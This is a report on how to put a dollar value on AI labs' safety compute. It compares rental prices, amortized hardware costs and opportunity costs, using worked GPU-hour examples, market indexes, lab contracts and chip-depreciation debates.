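# Pricing AI Labs' Safety Compute: Rental Price, Hardware Cost or Opportunity Cost

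## Safety compute and the three prices put on it

Safety compute is the time on specialised chips that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to study and limit the dangers of their own large AI models. It covers alignment research, safety evaluations, safeguards and monitoring. Anyone with access to the logs could count the hours of chip time, but budgets are in dollars, and the dollar value depends on the price assigned to each hour. That price can be the cost of renting the chip, the cost of owning it, or the value of the work the chip would otherwise have done. These prices can differ by a factor of ten, so the same month of research can look like a negligible expense or a serious sacrifice.

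Compute (the chips, data centres and power behind AI models) is Anthropic's biggest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same period in 2025.

### What the chips do and why labs ration them

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and an AI chip multiplies them quickly. In training, thousands of chips work together through text and other data, and the training software adjusts the model's numbers a little after each batch. Research mostly consists of smaller training runs, which staff use to test whether an idea is worth including in a big one. In serving, also called inference, the model's numbers stay fixed and the chips compute answers to users' requests one token (a word or piece of a word) at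 a time.

A chip can usually switch between these jobs, and labs divide their chips differently. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for serving and half for research and training. Anthropic leans further towards research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on compute for serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use.

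Chip time is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip Nvidia sells, but people also use the term loosely for Google's and Amazon's AI chips. A GPU-hour measures how long a job holds a chip, even if the chip is idle for part of that time. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. Two teams with equal GPU-hours, including safety research teams, may therefore do quite different amounts of calculation.

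Chips also differ in speed, so comparing chip counts across labs requires a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the quantity of any AI chip that has the same rated computing speed as one Nvidia H100, a widely used chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares chips by their rated number of 8-bit operations per second, which is 1,979 trillion for the H100. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 of an H100. The conversion is rough because it uses peak specifications, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that actual performance may vary.

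Labs ration chips internally because they cannot get more at short notice. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and in its filing it describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customer demand exceeds what it can supply, Tom's Hardware reports. In May 2026, Epoch AI described tight supply in the wider market and a rise of about 30 percent in GPU-hour prices that year. A lab's total compute is therefore close to fixed within any given month, so giving more hours to one team leaves fewer for the others.

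Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to the press report *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, helps to decide which ideas get compute, which involves ranking some 300 internal projects, according to Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Safety teams compete for the same chips and do not always get them. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company had pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured at the time. When he resigned, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", as Fortune (2024) reported.

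From outside, these credits look more like permission to use chips than payment for them. If labs auctioned chip time among their own teams, the winning bids would set a price for the safety team's chip time. Without such an auction, anyone who wants a dollar figure has to supply the price themselves.

### The kinds of safety compute

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend and accept human oversight. Alignment experiments use chips much as other research does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives current examples: improving the reward models that score a model's behaviour during training, training models to be honest about what they have done, and reducing their tendency to exploit flaws in the grading. To test such a change, a team would typically train one model with it and one without, then sample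 many answers from both.

Evaluations run a model without training it. A lab gives the model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability or habit, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and records how often it succeeds. The model's attempts take many hours of computing when the tasks are long or each one must be repeated many times.

Safeguard classifiers are models, usually small, that read users' requests or a product's answers while the lab serves the product, and block content such as instructions for making a weapon. The compute hours they use grow with customer traffic, regardless of the research plan. A lab can postpone an alignment experiment, but not a classifier that has to check an answer before the customer sees it.

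Monitoring watches agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps with little supervision. In the system OpenAI described in August 2026, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which review the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies considerably between workloads. At that rate, 100,000 GPU-hours of agent work need another 20,000 GPU-hours of monitoring.

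People can reasonably disagree about which compute hours count as safety. Training a model not to cheat on its graders, for example, makes it safer but also makes it a better product. What to count is a separate question from how to price it, so from here on this report takes the set of safety hours as given.

### Three prices, and the cash a lab pays

The rental price is what an outside customer pays for a GPU-hour under a stated type of contract. The type of contract matters because an hour bought on demand is a different good from an hour within a three-year reservation. Even a lab that rents all its compute can pay a different price from today's rental price, since it may have signed its contract years ago and received a volume discount.

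The amortized cost is the purchase cost of the hardware spread over its hours of use, plus the cost of energy. It suits an owner's accounts, and it depends on how many years of service the accountant assumes. However, the owner pays most of the money when buying the machines, and afterwards pays only the running costs.

The opportunity cost, which does not appear on any invoice, is the value of the best alternative use that the lab gives up. If a lab runs safety evaluations on chips that would otherwise have served paying customers, the opportunity cost is the revenue from serving them. The alternative may also be model training, whose value is much harder to put in dollars.

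Economists have a related but more exact concept, the shadow price, which is how much more of its objective a lab would achieve with one more GPU-hour when its total is otherwise fixed. The lab would give the extra hour to the most valuable job still waiting, and the gain from that job is the shadow price. It is measured in units of whatever the lab is trying to achieve, which could be revenue, research progress or a mixture, so it may need converting to dollars. This report uses the shadow price to define the opportunity cost more precisely, rather than as a fourth price.

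Extra cash cost is a poor measure of safety compute because a safety experiment often adds almost nothing to a lab's bills. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, with about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage. Under a contract like that, the lab owes the same amount whether its chips run an alignment experiment, serve customers or stand idle. Counting only extra cash would therefore make most safety compute appear free, along with most of the lab's other work.

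The opportunity cost of safety compute depends on what the chips would have done instead, and OpenAI has published some evidence. In August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, then an unreleased model, to research environments with higher security. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent, because researchers quickly found other uses for most of the chips.

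That is decent evidence that an hour of compute at a busy lab has an alternative use, and therefore that safety hours have an opportunity cost above zero. But it covers only one week and one class of workload, and the chips moved from one kind of research to another. It also doesn't show how many dollars the alternative use was worth.

### A thousand chips for a month

Take a safety team with 1,000 H100s for a month. An average month has 730 hours, so the team uses 730,000 GPU-hours.

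| Price | Per GPU-hour | Value of 730,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | $1.20 | $0.88 million |
| Rental price | $2.35 | $1.7 million |
| Opportunity cost (displaced revenue) | $11.75 | $8.6 million |

The team, the chips and the experiments are identical in every row. The three hourly prices are illustrative, and each is derived in its own section. The last price is the most debatable, because it assumes the chips would otherwise have served customers and counts all the revenue they would have earned.

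A thousand chips is a small allocation at a leading lab. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.25 to 2.19 million), so the team in the example would use less than a thousandth of that compute.

### Who needs the number, and what labs publish

A lab's compute share, which is its safety GPU-hours divided by all its GPU-hours, shows how the lab divides its chips, and calculating it requires no price. A price is needed to add chips to salaries or to compare a lab's effort with money spent elsewhere. An outsider judging a lab's commitment to safety wants to know what the lab gave up. A charitable funder may be choosing between paying for outside researchers' chip time and paying their wages. A regulator considering compulsory agent monitoring has to estimate the burden on companies, and a lab's own managers face such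 trade-offs each time they rank projects.

All three prices require a count of safety GPU-hours, and no lab's total has come to light. The closest figure is OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring, but the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) points out. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was shifting resources towards safety. Anthropic's figure is for staff rather than GPU-hours. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from model-building teams to work that includes alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

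Even safety headcounts are hard to get. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles and other public pages after the labs declined to provide staffing figures. It identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. All but xAI called the estimates too low but still gave no figures of their own. Anthropic added that safety was embedded across its key teams, and if so, a headcount would miss some of its safety work. Headcount is also a poor guide to chip use, since one researcher may use a handful of chips and another several thousand.

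So outsiders often estimate the number of chips from reported spending, which also requires a price. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024 by dividing a spending rate of about $3.58 billion a year by $1.95 per H100-equivalent-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers prices from about $1.50 to $2.50 an hour plausible. The same spending would pay for about 272,000 H100-equivalents at $1.50 an hour and about 163,000 at $2.50.

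## The rental price of compute

Two customers can rent an H100 on the same day at quite different hourly rates, depending on how long they commit for, whether the provider can take the chip back, and how large a cluster it belongs to.

### What each kind of contract buys

The loosest arrangement is spot rental, in which a provider sells spare capacity and may take it back at short notice. It suits jobs that save their progress often and can restart elsewhere. On-demand customers start and stop when they like and pay an hourly list price. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that providers rarely change these prices. When demand rises, the list price can therefore stay the same even when no chips are left to rent.

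A customer on a one-year contract pays for reserved capacity whether or not the chips are busy, and usually pays about a quarter of the total in advance. In exchange, the hourly rate is normally lower. In October 2025, H100s mostly cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour on demand and $1.45 to $1.95 on a one-year contract, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

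Most of the compute that AI labs rent comes in much larger blocks. SemiAnalysis describes four- or five-year contracts for whole clusters that draw at least 50 megawatts, enough to run about 24,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips. The lab has a say in the storage and networking, and the provider can borrow against the contract to build the cluster. The chips share a fast network, so they can all work on one training run, which the same number of chips scattered over twenty data centres could not do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that labs also need to keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) and customers' information secure, which rules out most of the spot market.

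A rental price also covers more than the chip. The consultancy BCG lists ordinary processors, networking, storage and support among the costs that quotes often hide, along with time lost to downtime, setup and debugging. A cheap GPU-hour from a provider whose network keeps failing may be worth less than an expensive one.

Longer commitments bring lower prices only while providers have spare chips. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis saw customers competing to pay $14 an hour for Amazon's B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, through spot access, which is supposed to be the cheaper option.

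### From $1.70 to $2.35, and since

SemiAnalysis's index of one-year H100 contracts is the best-documented price series for one kind of rental. Each month the firm surveys more than 100 market participants, including buyers and specialised cloud companies (neoclouds). It publishes the 25th to 75th percentile range of prices, which it checks against transaction data and deals it helps arrange. The firm chose one-year contracts because private negotiations set most rents, and posted prices tend to lag behind them.

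The index rose 38 percent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. These figures are the midpoints of the published ranges, and many customers paid 30 cents above or below them. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. Supply also tightened because memory prices rose sharply and some operators delayed or abandoned new servers. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April.

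The worked example of 1,000 H100s uses the $2.35 rental price from March. That price is clearly defined and comes from the kind of contract a medium-sized buyer would sign, but it is no longer current. SemiAnalysis's public range for April was $2.10 to $2.70, with a midpoint of $2.40, and as of mid-November the firm had published no figures for later months for that contract. Other measures suggest that rents kept rising. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual neocloud transactions in October, and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates, from 36 listings.

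| H100 rental measure | Date | Per GPU-hour | 1,000 H100s for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, midpoint | October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.24 million |
| One-year contract, midpoint | March 2026 | $2.35 | $1.72 million |
| One-year contract, midpoint | April 2026 | $2.40 | $1.75 million |
| Neocloud transactions | October 2026 | $2.74 | $2.00 million |
| Advertised rates, median | October 2026 | $3.53 | $2.58 million |

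The October figures come from different measures, so they don't extend the one-year series. The difference between measures can be larger than the change over time. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite H100 index, which fell from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026. It combines prices collected from cloud providers with the SemiAnalysis contract survey and gives the biggest clouds extra weight. A lab that used the composite to price its safety compute would have reported a slight drop while the one-year index rose 38 percent. The two indexes probably diverged because big clouds' posted prices barely moved during the shortage.

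### The SpaceX contracts

Labs' large contracts are mostly secret, but SpaceX had to disclose some terms when it sold shares to the public. SpaceX owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and rents part of xAI's Colossus data centres to competitors.

Google's contract is easier to convert into an hourly price. Verdict's *SpaceX signs $920m monthly cloud deal with Google ahead of IPO* reports that from October 2026 Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, plus processors, memory and other components. At 730 hours a month, the GPUs provide 80.3 million GPU-hours, which works out to $11.46 each. Dwarkesh rounds the payment to $900 million, which gives about $11.20.

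Google's $11.46 per chip-hour is far above $2.35, but according to Dwarkesh the chips are a blend of GB200s and GB300s, both much faster than an H100. If each counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, Google is paying about $4.60 per H100-equivalent-hour. (The $11.46 is close to the illustrative $11.75 for displaced revenue only by coincidence, since the $11.75 is for one H100.) Dwarkesh puts Google's rate at roughly twice the spot price of the same chips.

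Size, security and speed partly explain why such a large customer would pay double. Google called the deal "bridge capacity" for unexpectedly high demand for its agent platform, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures $920 million monthly Google deal for cloud compute*. The contract runs to June 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice after the end of 2026, so Google is committed to about six months at the full fee. This is in effect a short rental of an enormous cluster, and its rate is a poor guide to what a lab would pay for a firm five-year reservation.

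Anthropic's contract is harder to convert to an hourly price because the number of chips people usually quote does not match the payment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that under the original terms of May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month. The passage from SpaceX's filing that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes covers capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II. Fortune (2026) put the total at roughly 325,000 GPUs, which gives a price of $5.27 per GPU-hour. Many articles mention 220,000 GPUs, but xAI gives that number as the size of Colossus 1 alone, and using it raises the hourly price by almost half, to $7.78.

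Even the $5.27 is an average over different kinds of chips. Colossus 1 mixes H100s, H200s and GB200s, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* argues that this mix makes it poorly suited to training large models, though good enough for serving them. A safety team that needed to train a large model would probably find an average hour there worth less than its price.

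The payment has since grown. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Dividing that by the old count of 220,000 GPUs would give $19.30 per GPU-hour, but this isn't the deal's actual price because the larger payment buys more chips. Outsiders can't calculate the hourly price without a chip count for the enlarged deal.

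The headline total of $120.5 billion through 2029 is also a maximum. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) explains that the non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, by contrast, are mostly non-cancellable. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) reports Musk's statement that SpaceX had asked for the short original term. Because SpaceX can also leave, Anthropic is not simply paying extra for the freedom to do so.

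Anthropic pays more than one rental price for compute. It buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, and this costs more than long-term compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its short-term compute at $5.0 billion for one quarter. If Anthropic's safety teams used fewer chips, the company could presumably buy less short-term compute, so the short-term rate is a better guide to what their compute costs than the average over all contracts.

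### The case for using the rental price

Supporters of the rental price can argue that market rents are available to outsiders, whereas a lab's own costs are mostly private. The same rent also applies to every lab, so a lab that overpays under a bad contract gets no credit for a bigger safety budget. And the rent is close to what a university or charity would pay to do the same research, which is the comparison a funder needs. If these premises hold, the rental price is a fair common measure of safety compute.

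Outsiders can easily find list prices, but BCG says these rarely match what large customers pay, and that different indexes can show significantly different prices for the same GPU on the same day. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes informal brokers who offer second-hand capacity over WhatsApp and Telegram. The figures for newer chips are even further apart. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $9.52 for a B200 in late November, about 2.6 times the $3.68 in an undated reading of SemiAnalysis's composite. Rising rents could explain some of the gap, but its size is a reason not to rely on either number.

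Financial markets may provide better price data. Compute Desk (2026), a company that publishes rental indexes, announced in December that traders could buy and sell futures tied to its indexes on an EU-regulated venue. The company says it builds the indexes from verified private deals for bulk, reserved capacity. If so, they would be closer to what labs buy than any list price. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reported in November that the larger exchanges CME and ICE were still waiting for American regulators to approve their compute futures, and that the regulators might question whether compute is standardised enough to trade this way.

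The premise that one price fits every lab is also weak because labs own different chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an October 2026 finding by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that rents had risen 35 percent for H100s and 160 percent for H200s since January. The two chips have the same rated computing speed (the H200 has more memory), so both count as one H100-equivalent. Yet on these figures the H200's rent nearly doubled relative to the H100's. Applying one H100 rent to every lab's H100-equivalents would therefore undervalue the hours of a lab with many H200s. Using a separate rent for each type of chip would fix this, but would require a breakdown of each lab's fleet.

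The third premise, about outside researchers, is the most convincing of the three. An independent group that wanted 1,000 H100s for a year would negotiate the kind of contract SemiAnalysis tracks, but it might not get one. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none available. The published rent is hard to interpret during a shortage because it mostly reflects what the buyers who found supply paid. The outside group would also lack access to a lab's unreleased models, so some of the research would be impossible at any rent.

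Labs are also large enough to move the price. SemiAnalysis notes that they have kept supply out of the shorter-term market by renewing their H100 and H200 contracts, and have rented extra chips in that market. If OpenAI offered a tenth of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for rent, the price would surely drop. A busy market could absorb 1,000 chips with much less effect. The market rent can therefore be a reasonable estimate of the value of compute for a modest safety project, but far off for a lab's entire fleet.

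The rent can also change a safety budget when the safety work stays the same. The team with 1,000 H100s used $1.24 million of compute a month at October 2025's one-year price and $1.72 million at March 2026's. Dwarkesh argues that if an H100-equivalent could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year. The same team would then be using more than $20 million of compute a month, purely because other people had found a more lucrative use for the chips. The figure should rise if it is meant to measure what the lab gives up, but anyone tracking whether the lab is doing more safety research from year to year should hold the price fixed or compare GPU-hours.

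### When the rental price equals the opportunity cost

The rental price and the opportunity cost are equal under certain conditions. Let *b* be the price at which a lab can rent one more GPU-hour, *s* the net amount it would receive for renting one out, and *v* the dollar value of the best job still waiting for chips.

If *v* is higher than *b*, the lab gains by renting another hour and doing the job. It keeps renting, working down its list of waiting jobs, until the next one is worth no more than *b*. If *v* is lower than *s*, the lab does better to let the hour out than to use it. It keeps doing so until the next job it would have to drop is worth at least *s*. A lab that can do both freely therefore ends up with

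*s* ≤ *v* ≤ *b*

and if the buying and letting prices are equal, *v* equals the rental price. An hour of safety research then costs the lab exactly that much, because the lab could have let the hour out for the same amount, or could rent a replacement.

In practice the two prices differ. Suppose a lab can rent H100s at $2.35 an hour but would net only $1.90 for its own, because a customer would want a discount for taking over part of someone else's contract. The opportunity cost of the team's 730,000 GPU-hours is then between $1.39 million and $1.72 million. That range is fairly narrow, so there would be little to argue about if labs really faced these conditions.

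In 2026, these limits on the opportunity cost mostly did not hold. When capacity is sold out, a lab cannot rent at *b*, so there is no upper limit. The best waiting job might be worth $3 an hour or $30, and a reader could not tell which from the published rent. The lower limit fails when a lab cannot let its chips out. BCG says that a customer with unused reserved capacity can often do little except sell it back to the original provider. SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them, so resale is sometimes possible. But a lab might refuse to have strangers on a cluster that holds its model weights, even if its contract allowed subletting. If a lab cannot let its chips out and has no other work waiting for them, the opportunity cost of using them for safety work could be close to zero.

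Actual deals still give some evidence about *v*. A company that agrees to pay $11.46 for a GB200 or GB300 hour presumably expects to get at least that much value from it. On the supply side, SpaceX wrote in its filing, quoted by Mint, that renting out Colossus makes money from unused capacity and lets it reclaim the chips for its own projects if needed. As long as SpaceX prefers to rent those chips out, they are probably worth less to it than the rent. If it had used some of them for safety research, the forgone rent would be a sound estimate of the cost.

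Contract length also matters. A lab that can only rent by the year compares *b* with the value it expects over the whole year, so *v* can be well above the rent in a busy month and well below it in a slow one. A week of safety evaluations just before a product launch could cost far more than the annual rate implies.

### Safety research done by AI agents

A similar choice arises when AI agents do the safety research, for instance by writing code, running experiments and checking one another's results. The two obvious prices for the tokens they generate are the public API rate, which outside developers pay per million tokens to use the model, and the serving cost, which is what the lab spends on chips and power to produce the tokens. The API rate is roughly equivalent to the rental price, since it is what an outsider would pay for the same work.

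Suppose a lab's agents use 10 billion tokens on safety research in a month. SemiAnalysis said its own heavy use of AI tools cost about $5 per million tokens on average, and at that rate the agents' tokens would be worth $50,000. The serving cost depends on the lab's profit margin, and Dwarkesh guesses that Anthropic's is above 80 percent on one of its top models, up from 40 percent across the company in 2025. At 80 percent, the tokens cost the lab $10,000 to produce, a fifth of their value at the API rate, and at 40 percent they cost $30,000.

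Serving cost still depends on the hourly rate the lab assigns to its chips. If the $10,000 is based on an old, cheap contract and the agents' extra work forces the lab to rent chips at twice that rate, the tokens cost $20,000. Dwarkesh similarly says that his 80 percent may not hold for the most recently acquired compute.

The right price depends on what the agents displace. If the lab turns customers away to run its agents, it loses roughly the API revenue from those customers, after any discounts. If the agents run overnight on chips that would otherwise be idle, the lab pays for little more than the electricity. BCG expects token prices to start varying with demand, so that an overnight batch job would cost less than serving a customer at nine in the morning. An unreleased model has no API rate, so for research with one, the lab has to use the serving cost or the price of a similar model.

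Research agents also start experiments that use GPU-hours directly, so it's easy to mix the two kinds of price without noticing. Suppose the experiments take 20,000 H100-hours, worth $47,000 at $2.35 an hour. With tokens priced at the API rate, the whole project comes to $97,000, and the agents' thinking makes up about half of it. With tokens priced at serving cost, the total is $57,000, and thinking makes up less than a fifth. The larger total includes the lab's profit margin on the tokens but not on the experiments, even though both may have run on the same chips.

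## The amortized cost of hardware

A lab that owns its chips pays for them upfront, so an hourly price has to be calculated by dividing that payment among the hours the chips run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, developed a method for doing this for well-known AI models. The method also works for safety experiments, because it requires only which chips a job used, when it started and how many GPU-hours it took.

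### From a purchase price to an hourly cost

The first step is to find each chip's installed cost, which includes the server and the network. The server adds ordinary processors, memory and links between chips, and the network connects the servers. Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip's price by about 1.64 to cover the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, sold for $15,000 in 2020. Its server factor was 1.66, so with the network included it cost about $31,000 installed.

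The chip then loses value with age, because newer chips offer more computing per dollar. The authors put this improvement at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a dollar buys 10^0.14, or about 1.38 times, as much computing each year, and a year-old chip is worth about 72 percent of what it cost. The value of a chip at the start of a job is

*V* = *A* / 10^(*r* × *t*)

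where *V* is the starting value per chip, *A* is the acquisition cost per chip (including server and network), *r* is the 0.14 rate, and *t* is the number of years since the hardware became available. For GPUs, the authors start counting 90 days after a chip goes on sale, to allow for delivery.

The hardware cost of the job is the value the chips lose while it runs:

*C* ≈ *V* × (*H* / 8,760) × *r* × ln 10

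Here *C* is the amortized hardware cost, *H* is the number of GPU-hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Multiplying *r* by ln 10 (about 2.303) converts it from powers of ten per year to a continuous rate of about 0.32 a year. The formula approximates a curve with a straight line. Over a full year it gives a loss of 32 percent instead of the exact 28 percent, but most training runs are much shorter, so the error is small.

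Energy is the last item:

*E* = *p* × *W* × *u* × *q* × *H*

*E* is the energy cost and *p* the price of a kilowatt-hour. *W* is the rated power, in kilowatts, of a chip with its share of the server, and *u* is the fraction of that power it actually draws, estimated at 75 percent for GPUs. *q* is the data centre's total power use divided by that of its computing equipment, about 1.1 for the largest cloud companies and 1.25 elsewhere. The amortized cost of the job is *C* + *E*, and dividing it by *H* gives the price per GPU-hour.

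### What the method showed for models up to 2023

Cottier and colleagues applied these formulas to the largest training runs between late 2015 and the end of 2023. The most expensive was OpenAI's GPT-4. Its hardware cost about $800 million to acquire, but the amortized cost of the final training run, including energy, was about $40 million because the chips could be used for years afterward. A three-month run on chips that were a year old at the start would account for only about 6 percent of their purchase price.

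The difference between purchase price and amortized cost also matters for safety teams. A company that lent its alignment researchers 1,000 chips costing $40,000 each for a month could truthfully say it had given them the use of $40 million of hardware. At an amortized cost of $1.20 per chip per hour, that month of use would cost $0.88 million.

The paper also prices the training runs at cloud rental rates, which gives costs about twice as large on average. It favors the amortized figure wherever there is enough information to calculate it. Large developers usually own their hardware or have private deals, so public rental prices probably overstate what they pay. The amortized figure can also be broken down by component. On average, chips account for 44 percent, the rest of the servers for 29 percent, networking for 17 percent and energy for 9 percent.

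That reasoning is sensible for a company that owns its chips, but the direct evidence is thin. It comes from only two models with independently known costs, and the amortized estimate was too low for both. Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.98 million according to its training logbook, compared with a rental estimate of $1.5 million and an amortized estimate of $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an openly developed model, the project's grant implies a cost of about $1.2 million, between the rental estimate of $2 million and the amortized estimate of $0.8 to $0.9 million.

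One likely reason is that the method leaves out the cost of the data centre building, the maintenance staff, and interest on the money used to buy the hardware. Microsoft (2026) gives a rough idea of the building's share. In the last quarter of 2025, about two thirds of its capital spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors, and the rest on assets meant to last 15 years or more. At that ratio, a $40,000 chip would need $20,000 of long-lived assets, which adds about $0.15 an hour over 15 years. This figure depends on how long the buildings are assumed to last, which is an accounting choice. Microsoft extended the assumed life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. Over 25 years, the same assets would add only $0.09 an hour.

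### From $40,000 to $1.20 an hour

Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, uses $40,000 as the full cost of an H100 bought in the second half of 2023, including its share of the server, network and storage. Under the Cottier formula, a newly available chip at that price costs $1.47 an hour in its first year. The same chip costs $1.07 an hour for a job that starts a year later, and $0.77 after two years. (The $1.47 is the rate at the start of the first year, and the exact curve averages $1.26 over the whole of it.)

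Most company accounts use a simpler rule, straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year of an assumed useful life. The $40,000 chip costs $1.14 an hour over four years (35,040 hours), or $0.76 an hour over six.

Suppose the chip and its share of the server have a rated power of 1 kilowatt, and electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. With the 75 percent draw and the 1.1 overhead, energy costs about $0.06 an hour. Adding this to the four-year figure gives the $1.20 used in the worked examples. An error in the energy figure hardly matters, since doubling it would only raise the total to $1.26.

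Idle time matters more. The hardware cost is $1.14 per hour only if the chip is busy for every hour of its four years. If jobs occupy it only 70 percent of the time, as Zeoli assumes, and must cover the whole purchase price, the cost rises to $1.63 per hour of use. A lab that charges its safety team $1.14 leaves the cost of idle hours out of every team's budget.

### How long does an AI chip last?

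Amortizing hardware over six years instead of four lowers the hardware price by a third, and in 2025 and 2026 investors argued publicly about which lifetimes companies could honestly use. Alphabet and Microsoft depreciate servers over six years, up from three in 2020, according to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025). Amazon had also reached six years by 2024, but went back to five for some equipment in 2025. That same year, Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. The change cut Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026).

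The investor Michael Burry argues that these lives are too long and make profits look too high. According to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026), he estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. The critics' main evidence is that Nvidia now releases new chips every year instead of every 18 to 24 months. Jarc, a critic quoted in Fortune (2025), puts the chips' true economic life at one or two years, while The Economist tested a life of three years.

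According to the National Law Review, Nvidia answered that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they see the chips last that long. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that the chips last eight years or more, according to iXBT's *Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in buyers believing that its chips last a long time.

| Assumed life | Hardware per hour | With energy | 1,000 chips for a month |
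|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (top of Jarc's range) | $2.28 | $2.34 | $1.71 million |
| 3 years (The Economist's test) | $1.52 | $1.58 | $1.15 million |
| 4 years (used in the examples) | $1.14 | $1.20 | $0.88 million |
| 5.5 years (Meta) | $0.83 | $0.89 | $0.65 million |
| 6 years (Microsoft, Alphabet) | $0.76 | $0.82 | $0.60 million |
| 8 years (Huang) | $0.57 | $0.63 | $0.46 million |

Some of the disagreement is about how long the chips physically last. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* reports an anonymous Google architect's claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years, but also reports that Google's own seven- and eight-year-old chips are still fully used. Replacement records support the longer estimates. Zeoli cites a cluster that ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, and replaced six cards in total. Both types failed at a rate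 of under 1 percent a year, though the H100s had not been running for long.

A working chip can still be obsolete if it costs more to run than it earns. The A100 hasn't reached that point. Six years after its launch, it rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, Zeoli reports, and costs about $0.40 an hour to run, so a life of one or two years is hard to defend for this generation. But these figures don't show that the charge should be equal every year, because a chip earns much more when it is new. Zeoli would prefer a front-loaded schedule, which would charge $11,400 ($1.30 an hour) for the $40,000 chip in its first year and $1,900 ($0.22 an hour) in its sixth.

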